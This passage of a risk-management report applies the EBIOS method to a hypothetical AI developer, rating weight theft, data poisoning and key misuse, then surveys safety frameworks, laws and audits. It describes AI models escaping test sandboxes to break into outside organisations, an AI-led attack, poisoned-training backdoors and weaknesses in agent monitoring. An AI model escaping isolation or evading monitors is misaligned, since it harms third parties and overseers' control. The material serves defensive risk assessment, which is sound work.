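| Risk source | Target objective | Motivation | Resources | Relevance | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State intelligence service | Obtain the weights | +++ | +++ | High | Cloud provider |
| State intelligence service | Sabotage the model during training | ++ | +++ | High | Data contractor |
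| Criminal group | Use the unfiltered model to attack other companies | ++ | ++ | Medium | Evaluator |

No pair threatens the service to users. The team accepts this gap and leaves outages to the baseline because an outage is the least severe of the four events. It records this reason so that a later team can disagree with it.

### Workshop 3: which partner is easiest to attack?

The team uses the broader definition of penetration, which is a partner's greatest influence over any business value. The contractor gets a 2 because it writes only a small share of the training examples and never logs in to Larkfield's network. The evaluator gets a 3 because it holds an unfiltered key.

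| Partner | Dependency | Penetration | Maturity | Trust | Calculation | Threat level | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data contractor | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 / 2 | 3.0 | Danger |
| Cloud provider | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 16 / 12 | 1.33 | Control |
| Evaluator | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 / 6 | 1.0 | Control |

Only the cloud provider holds the weights, but the contractor's threat level is more than twice as high because its security is less mature. If the contractor's security were as mature as the cloud provider's, its threat level would be 0.75, the lowest of the three. The score measures how easily an attacker could use a partner, not how much harm would follow.

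The order doesn't depend on the trust scores. ANSSI suggests that a team can leave trust out of the formula when an attacker would use a partner as an intermediary, against the partner's interests. That describes all three paths here. Without trust, the contractor scores 6, the cloud provider 4 and the evaluator 3.

In principle, Larkfield must get the contractor out of the danger zone or stop working with it. ANSSI gives an example of a looser rule, which tolerates a partner in that zone if its maturity and trust are both at least 3, but the contractor fails on both counts. Larkfield compares four ways to lower the score:

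| Change | New threat level |
|---|---|
| Raise the contractor's maturity from 1 to 2 | 1.5 |
| Cut its penetration from 2 to 1 | 1.5 |
| Raise trust from 2 to 3 | 2.0 |
| Hire a second contractor, cutting dependency from 3 to 2 | 2.0 |

ANSSI recommends starting with the criterion that scores worst, is cheapest to improve or would help most against the scenarios. The contractor scores worst on maturity, and basic security rules cost little to adopt. Cutting penetration would also halve the score, but Larkfield would have to stop using most of the data it pays for, so it chooses to improve maturity. The official score stays at 3.0 until the contractor has made the improvements.

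Larkfield also has to look beyond its direct partners. ANSSI's supplement advises assessing the suppliers of any partner in the control zone, and also those suppliers' own suppliers if the partner is in the danger zone. The team learns that the contractor passes some work to a second firm, which recruits writers through an online marketplace that doesn't check their identities. A spy could therefore sign up under a false name without bribing anyone.

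ANSSI also suggests drawing a separate map of partners for each phase of work. The evaluator needs its key only during test campaigns. If Larkfield cancels the key between campaigns, the evaluator's penetration falls to 1 and its threat level to 0.33 for those months.

### Workshop 4: how far would each attack get?

The society scale has five levels, so the team follows ANSSI's advice and uses five levels of likelihood too. ANSSI gives indicative percentages for single actions, which the team applies to whole scenarios: V0 is below 3%, V1 is 3% to 20%, V2 is 20% to 60%, V3 is 60% to 90% and V4 is above 90%.

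The team scores each action from 0 to 4 on the same bands. Each path is a single chain, so under the standard method its score is the lowest score of any action in it.

| Path | Actions and scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Theft through the cloud provider | Bribe an administrator (2), reach the machines that run the model (3), read the weights despite the processor's protection (1), copy them out unnoticed (2) | 1 |
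| Poisoning through the contractor | Join as a writer (4), get a few hundred poisoned examples past the checks (3), have the hidden behaviour survive later training (1), avoid detection in tests (3) | 1 |
| Misuse through the evaluator | Deceive an employee with a fake email (3), find the key (2), use it for hours before anyone notices (3) | 2 |

Poisoning is the hardest path to score. In February 2025, ANSSI and its partners wrote that it takes significant effort because developers' practices tend to make models more resistant. The 250-document experiment later that year showed that an attacker may need very few examples, but it didn't settle whether a backdoor survives safety training. The team therefore scores the two steps separately, giving a high score to inserting the examples and a low one to the backdoor surviving safety training.

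ANSSI's advanced method allows the team to raise a scenario's likelihood by one level if the attacker is especially determined and would persist after repeated failures. The team had given the state three plus signs for its motivation to steal the weights but only two for sabotage, so it raises the likelihood of theft to V2 and leaves poisoning at V1. Misuse through the evaluator stays at V2.

### Workshop 5: ranking and treatment

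Before anyone sees the results, management agrees to score each risk by adding its severity for society to its likelihood level. A total of 7 or more is high, 5 or 6 is moderate, and 4 or less is low. If two risks tie, the more severe one ranks first.

| Rank | Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Total | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | State steals the weights through the cloud provider | 5 | V2 | 7 | High |
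| 2 | State poisons the model through the contractor | 5 | V1 | 6 | Moderate |
| 3 | Criminals use the evaluator's key | 3 | V2 | 5 | Moderate |

The theft and the poisoning are equally severe, and the theft ranks higher only because the team raised its likelihood to reflect the state's determination. The contractor is still the easier partner to attack, and Larkfield has to deal with it because any partner in the danger zone needs treatment, whatever the rank of its scenario.

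| Measure | Owner | Main obstacle | Deadline | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit and monitor data leaving the machines that hold the weights | Head of infrastructure | The provider must share its logs | 9 months | Theft falls from V2 to V1, total 6 |
| Audit the contractor, and require identity checks by its subcontractors | Head of data | The marketplace may refuse | 6 months | Threat level falls from 3.0 to 1.5 |
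| Record who wrote each training example | Head of data | Old data has no such record | 3 months | Faster removal of bad data |
| Issue keys that expire daily and work only from the evaluator's network | Security lead | Interrupts long tests | 1 month | Misuse falls from V2 to V1, total 4 |

The first measure lowers the score for unnoticed copying of the weights from 2 to 0. The state's determination then raises the result to V1. Severity stays at 5 because a thief who still succeeded would have the same model.

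The measures for the contractor don't change the poisoning scenario's place on the grid. They might lower the score for inserting the examples from 3 to 2, but the later training already brings the path's result down to 1. The standard method gives a team credit for making an action harder only if that action is already the hardest or becomes the hardest. Larkfield should keep the measures anyway, because the score of 1 for surviving the later training is based on little evidence. If new research raised that score to 3, the checks on writers would become the main defence.

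ANSSI suggests mapping the remaining risks at each milestone, such as three and six months. Larkfield's maps would show the theft as a high risk at both dates, because the limit on outgoing data takes nine months. That is too long to leave a high risk untreated, so Larkfield decides not to serve the successor to customers until the limit works. Until then, the weights stay on the training cluster, which needs far less outgoing capacity than a public service.

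For each remaining risk, ANSSI provides a form that covers the weaknesses an attacker could still exploit, aggravating causes such as negligence, the ratings before and after treatment, and how the risk will be monitored. On the form for the theft, Larkfield notes that the provider's technicians still have physical access to the machines. It will test the monitoring every three months by copying out a large dummy file. This test is more informative than some of ANSSI's example indicators, such as the share of measures under way or the budget spent, which show whether people are carrying out the plan but not whether a thief would still succeed.

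### Adding a scenario without an attacker

So far, the study contains only deliberate attacks. After the incidents of 2026, the team adds another feared event for intended behaviour: "a running copy of any of our models attacks a third party". In the scenario, the successor can't solve a hacking task, finds that the evaluator's hosting company has left an internet connection open, and breaks into an outside organisation while looking for another way to pass. The team rates the event 3 for the company and 3 for society, assuming that the worst plausible case is the loss of a vital service in one region. The public cases so far would rate lower.

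To estimate the likelihood, the team starts from the two published rates, Anthropic's 1 run in 23,500 and the UK AI Security Institute's 1 in 12, and chooses 1 in 500, roughly their geometric mean. If the 2,000 planned runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − (499/500)^2000, or about 98%. This likelihood is rated V4, which brings the total to 7.

The escape is now a high risk, like the theft, and ranks below it only because it is less severe. The evaluator had the lowest threat level of the three partners, and the criminals' path through it ranked last of the three risks. Both ratings were correct, because they concerned how an attacker might use the evaluator, and the escape doesn't need an attacker.

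However, the likelihoods for the attacks are the chance of success if somebody tries, whereas the 98% is the chance that an escape happens at all. To compare them fairly, the team estimates how likely somebody is to attempt each attack this year and multiplies that by the attack's chance of success. It also gives level 5 a weight of 100 and level 3 a weight of 1, because each level of the society scale represents roughly ten times as much harm as the one below.

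| Risk | Chance of an attempt | Chance of success | Chance in a year | Weight | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | 25% | 30% | 7.5% | 100 | 7.5 |
| Poisoning | 25% | 10% | 2.5% | 100 | 2.5 |
| Escape from the test | – | – | 98% | 1 | 0.98 |
| Misuse of the key | 50% | 30% | 15% | 1 | 0.15 |

The escape ranks third by this measure, and that may be too high, since most escapes would do less harm than the worst case. The theft is first in both rankings, so Larkfield can be fairly confident about its top priority. The escape's rank depends on whether management cares more about how often harm happens or how much harm to expect.

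Management decides to treat the escape as a high risk, because it doesn't want to accept a near-certain break-in at an organisation that never agreed to take part. It postpones the next test campaign by two weeks. In that time, the evaluator will move the tests to machines with no route to the internet, check this from inside the test environment, and give a named person the authority to stop a run. The team expects these changes to reduce the likelihood to V1 rather than V0, because a model might find an unknown flaw in the software that isolates it.

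### Does the decision survive a different estimate?

The rate of 1 in 500 is the weakest number in the study, so the team varies it and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Assumed rate of escape | Chance of at least one in 2,000 runs | Likelihood | Total | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 23,500 | 8% | V1 | 4 | Low |
| 1 in 5,000 | 33% | V2 | 5 | Moderate |
| 1 in 500 | 98% | V4 | 7 | High |
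| 1 in 12 | Almost 100% | V4 | 7 | High |

The grid alone can't support the decision, because the risk is high only if the escape rate is above about 1 in 870, and the published figures range from far below that to far above it. At the lowest published rate, the risk is acceptable and Larkfield wouldn't have to do anything. The runs also may not be independent. If escapes cluster, as when one agent reuses what another left behind, the chance of at least one escape is lower for the same average rate.

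A trial wouldn't answer the question in time. To show with 95% confidence that the escape rate is below 1 in 870, the evaluator would need about 2,600 independent runs without an escape, more than it plans to do all year.

Larkfield keeps the postponement, but for a different reason. A two-week delay is worthwhile even to avoid an 8% chance of breaking into a stranger's systems, so management doesn't need to know which rate is right. It records this reason beside the decision in place of the V4 rating. The measures for the cloud provider and the contractor stay the same because they don't depend on the escape rate. If isolating the tests took nine months, the rate would matter much more, and Larkfield might do better to cut the number of runs or drop the tasks that no model has solved.

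## Who carries out and checks these assessments, and how well?

At Larkfield, the company's own staff rated the risks and its management accepted those that remained. If they had left out a supplier or chosen a conveniently low escape rate, an outsider could not easily have noticed. Real developers also mostly assess themselves. Most of what they publish about this is their safety frameworks, which are policies that explain how they assess and limit severe risks from their models.

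### What the safety frameworks cover

SaferAI, which devised the six-step method for calculating risk, has also compared these policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The study covers 12 companies that had published a safety framework, as they had promised to do at the AI Seoul Summit or after it was announced. Six others, including Mistral AI and MiniMax, had made the promise but had not published one. The study doesn't use the EBIOS steps, so the table is an interpretation of its findings.

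| Step in EBIOS | What the frameworks contain |
|---|---|
| Business values | Measures against theft of the model, from nearly three pages at Amazon to one vague statement at xAI |
| Feared events | At most companies, catastrophes in two to four areas, such as weapons and cyberattacks |
| Risk sources | Mainly the model's capabilities; ten of the 12 companies say little or nothing about tracking outside changes, such as attackers' growing abilities |
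| Stakeholders | Suppliers appear under information security, if at all |
| Scenarios | Concrete examples from Meta and xAI, but no ratings of probability and severity from anyone |
| Residual risk | No company demonstrates that its measures would keep risk below a stated limit |

The frameworks mostly deal with what people could do with a model, whereas an EBIOS study examines how attackers could compromise the developer. Meta, for example, describes an attacker who uses AI to break into a fully patched corporate network and steal secrets or demand a ransom. This is close to an EBIOS strategic scenario, except that the target is another company, not the developer.

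Suppliers get little attention as a result. The version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored listed the supply chain as one of six categories of security measures. A category like that may lead a company to check its suppliers, but it doesn't determine which to check first. None of SaferAI's four dimensions is about suppliers, so a company could score well without having mapped its suppliers.

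Some developers also refer to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The usual grounds are that the model lacks dangerous abilities, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had them, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Google DeepMind gives the most detail on what would go into a safety case, while OpenAI and Meta only mention safety cases or similar approaches. A developer could use an EBIOS study as evidence in a safety case, but a ranking of risks wouldn't be enough by itself, because a risk's rank doesn't establish whether it is acceptable.

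### SaferAI's scores

The researchers took 65 criteria from an earlier proposal for applying risk management methods from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries to AI. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving more weight to criteria they considered more important and equal weight to four dimensions. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The last column below shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

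| Dimension | Median | Highest company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The gap is widest for governance, where companies could set up board committees and appoint risk officers, as banks and airlines do. Even the combined best practices reach only 39% for analysis and evaluation, possibly because nobody has yet worked out good methods for AI.

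Nine companies scored zero on looking for unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored at most 10%. OpenAI once did better, when an early version of its framework set up a dedicated workstream for new categories of risk. Larkfield added its escape scenario only after other companies' models had escaped. A developer with no process for finding unfamiliar risks will often learn about them only after an accident at another company, or sometimes at its own.

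Meta scored highest on risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept, with only 22%. xAI sets a limit for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither states what probability of such an event it would accept. A company could therefore proceed with a 1% or a 20% yearly chance of disaster without contradicting its framework.

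These scores measure what a company writes down, and it may do more or less than that. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. A company also earns credit for having a threshold, even one so high that no dangerous model would reach it. Small differences in rank mean little, and another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% where SaferAI gave it 21%. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The near-zero results are more reliable than the ranking, because it is easier to agree that a topic is missing than to judge how well a company has covered it.

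### Frameworks that have changed

Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them. In August 2025 xAI dropped a commitment to have outside testers attack its safeguards, and replaced "would" with "may" in several places. Google DeepMind kept a threshold for AI that makes AI research substantially faster, but removed its example of research going twice as fast as in 2020–2024. The company also stopped naming the three councils that review its decisions, and allowed itself to justify a release by comparing its risk with competitors'. SaferAI found no clear justification for these changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies had learned something or lowered their standards.

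Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Version 3 of its policy drops the promise to pause unilaterally if the company's safeguards are inadequate, and is built around two kinds of document, Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. SaferAI scored version 2.2, so the 34% applies to a policy that Anthropic has replaced. Google DeepMind's score may also be out of date, because *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2026 edition of DeepMind's framework.

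### What the law requires

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice take on the most detailed duties. They must identify systemic risks, model how each could lead to harm, and protect their models against the non-state attackers described earlier. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that signatories may express their estimates as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. An EBIOS grid would therefore be acceptable. When signatories compare a risk with their acceptance criteria, they must also leave a safety margin in case their tests have missed some of the model's abilities or someone gets around the safeguards.

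In the United States, the duties come from state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use of their models, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because it is hard to show that a company broke its framework if it only said what it "may" do.

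New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure that includes later fine-tuning, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks, outside evaluation, the security of model weights and incident response, among other subjects. These subjects clearly apply to evaluators and companies that store model weights, but less clearly to data contractors and software suppliers.

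Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) adds that these companies must review the framework every year and, every three months, send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The research model behind the Hugging Face attack would belong in such a summary.

A developer must report a critical incident within 72 hours of establishing that one has happened or learning facts that give it good reason to think so. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours. If the law had applied in July 2026 and covered the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would have had to report by 23 July, three days after it made the connection and ten days after the attack ended. A quick report can help the next victim, but a developer can make one only if it notices what its models have done.

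Fines in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the first fine is at most 0.2% of that revenue, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit a week later. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new state research centre will help review the companies' frameworks.

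Illinois goes further with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. Each year, a large developer must hire a third party to audit whether it complies with the law. An audit covering a full year can't be finished before 2028.

Congress could still limit state requirements through the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 that would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November one of the bill's sponsors published a plan to let stricter state laws stand, but did not publish the full text. The bill's prospects are hard to judge because Democrats won both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes their approach to AI as not yet clear. In the meantime, developers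 should plan for the state deadlines.

### Internal auditors, outside auditors and embedded assessors

Someone other than the risk team can check an assessment in three main ways.

| | Internal audit | Third-party audit | Embedded assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | In principle, anything in the company | Confidential records, staff and model internals, as far as the contract allows | Similar to an employee's, usually on site |
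| Independence | Reports to the board but works for the company | Separate organisation, though the developer often chooses and pays it | Separate organisation that relies on the developer for access |
| Scope | Models, the systems around them, and decision-making | Ideally the whole company | So far, agent monitoring at Anthropic and one incident at OpenAI |

Internal audit is routine at banks and listed companies but rare among AI developers. Seven of SaferAI's 12 frameworks don't mention it. The EU Code requires a signatory to assign responsibility for checking that its risk management is adequate, and to have the results reported to the board or its equivalent. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests that internal auditors could do this work, with outside specialists where the company lacks expertise.

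According to Gomez and colleagues, conclusions about a model go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards and the developer keeps changing it. Findings about access controls last longer, and those about who makes decisions last longest. Major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a developer may release three between annual audits. An auditor could reasonably review supplier contracts once a year but should check the isolation of tests before every campaign.

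An outside auditor can examine the same things more independently, but the depth of these audits varies. Brundage and colleagues recommend that all frontier developers meet at least the lowest of their four assurance levels, which matches the best current practice. They recommend that developers closest to the state of the art soon reach the next level, where auditors rely less on the company's statements, see more confidential information and consider the company as a whole. Each finding should also list its assumptions and lapse when one of them stops being true.

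An audit's value depends on what the auditor has to decide. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor with that brief could confirm that Larkfield held all five workshops and recorded its reasons. She wouldn't have to judge whether V1 is the right likelihood for poisoning, although the company's security may depend on it. The Illinois audits could have the same weakness, since they also concern compliance.

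Embedded assessors work inside the developer with access like its own staff's. In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The investigators at OpenAI that summer worked under tighter limits and couldn't query the model that led the attack or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

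The chief executives of both companies have since committed to embedded assessments, and Anthropic's has committed to making them ongoing. Their usefulness will depend on the terms. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive details but not unwelcome findings, and the assessors would say whether the cuts affect their conclusions. Serious concerns that the company leaves unresolved would go to its board or another oversight body.

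### The case for outside checks, and the objections

Brundage and colleagues argue that AI companies should let independent experts examine confidential records and publish their conclusions, as other companies do with their financial accounts. A developer's own word that the risk is acceptable isn't enough when outsiders would bear most of the harm. Publishing everything wouldn't solve the problem, because some details would help attackers and others require an expert to interpret.

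The two embedded assessments support this argument, though two cases are too few to show how often outsiders will find something. METR found weaknesses at Anthropic that could have let an agent's behaviour go unnoticed. At OpenAI, it disagreed with the company about what the agents were trying to do, and therefore about what to protect. But some of the people recommending audits have a stake in whether they are adopted, since Brundage's co-authors include employees of METR and Apollo Research, which both assess AI models.

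Developers' most serious objection is that assessors could learn their secrets. Even if the weights never leave the developer's machines, an assessor on site may overhear plans unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting and supervising assessors and making them wait before taking certain other jobs. Assessors also need to keep their test questions secret, and according to Ziosi and colleagues, researchers have hardly explored how to protect both sides' secrets at once.

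A check that takes one person three weeks is a trivial expense for a developer that spends billions on computing, but a permanent team would also take up the time of the engineers who answer its questions. Checks on models cost the most because they need specialists and may delay a release. Ordinary security auditors can do much of the work on access controls and supplier contracts, so a developer can start with those.

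A shortage of expertise is harder to fix with money. METR took part in both embedded assessments, and Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute also turned to it after their own incidents. If METR misunderstands something about how agents behave, it may repeat the mistake at every company it visits. Sharing a supplier creates the same kind of risk. A developer can reduce the risk from a shared assessor by using a second one with different methods.

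Payment creates a less obvious conflict of interest. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and could sometimes block publication. An assessor who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks her to be. In SaferAI's study, all 12 companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outsiders' reports.

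Reformers have proposed paying auditors from a shared fund, having a regulator assign them in rotation and giving them a legal right to publish critical findings. Brundage and colleagues would also create a body to audit the auditors. If a regulator assigned auditors, developers could no longer choose their own, but the regulator would keep assigning the same organisations because so few are qualified. A right to publish doesn't require more assessors, and developers could put it in their contracts now.

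### What should an assessor compare the company with?

Even a well-informed and independent assessor needs to know what the assessment should include and how much risk is too much. Ziosi and colleagues found that neither is settled. Their review covers each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and sets out problems without proposing solutions.

One difficulty in setting the scope is deciding where the developer's responsibility ends. Traditional standards give each company a role, such as producer, provider or customer, but in frontier AI one company may fill several, and a customer who fine-tunes a model becomes a kind of producer. There is no standard way to list all the dependencies or to record who is responsible where two companies' systems meet. EBIOS has a practical rule that whatever the sponsor isn't responsible for becomes a stakeholder, but two companies may draw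 the boundary between them in different places. If Larkfield leaves the isolation of tests to its evaluator and the evaluator leaves it to its hosting company, each study can look complete while nobody checks the connection.

Experts also disagree about which harms to assess. Most developers focus on catastrophes, but Raman and colleagues would also set thresholds for discrimination and economic harm. Other researchers doubt that harms such as human rights violations can be rated by severity and likelihood. A company that waits for experts to agree will leave these harms out by default.

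There is less agreement on how much risk is acceptable in AI than in older industries. American aviation rules limit a failure that would prevent a safe landing to once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which don't require a direct estimate of likelihood. Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability shows only that harm is possible, and that its likelihood depends heavily on other factors, such as who might attack.

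Many developers avoid an absolute limit by assessing marginal risk, the amount a new model adds to some baseline. The baseline may be a competitor's model, the company's own previous one or the world before AI, and the choice can determine the result. For example, if a company accepted 10% more risk with each new model than with the last, the risk after ten releases would be 2.6 times what it was at the start.

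Using marginal risk has a precedent in European transport, where a new system must be at least as safe as the existing ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that fixed limits could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals ignore them. That is a reason for companies to agree on limits together, because a careful company that lowers its standards to match its rivals makes the baseline worse for everyone. A developer that uses marginal risk should at least keep one fixed baseline, such as its own model from a particular year, and report the total change in risk since then.

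For now, an auditor at Larkfield could confirm that management chose its scoring rule before seeing the results and then followed it. But if she thought a total of 7 was too lenient a threshold for high risk, she would have no agreed standard to cite.
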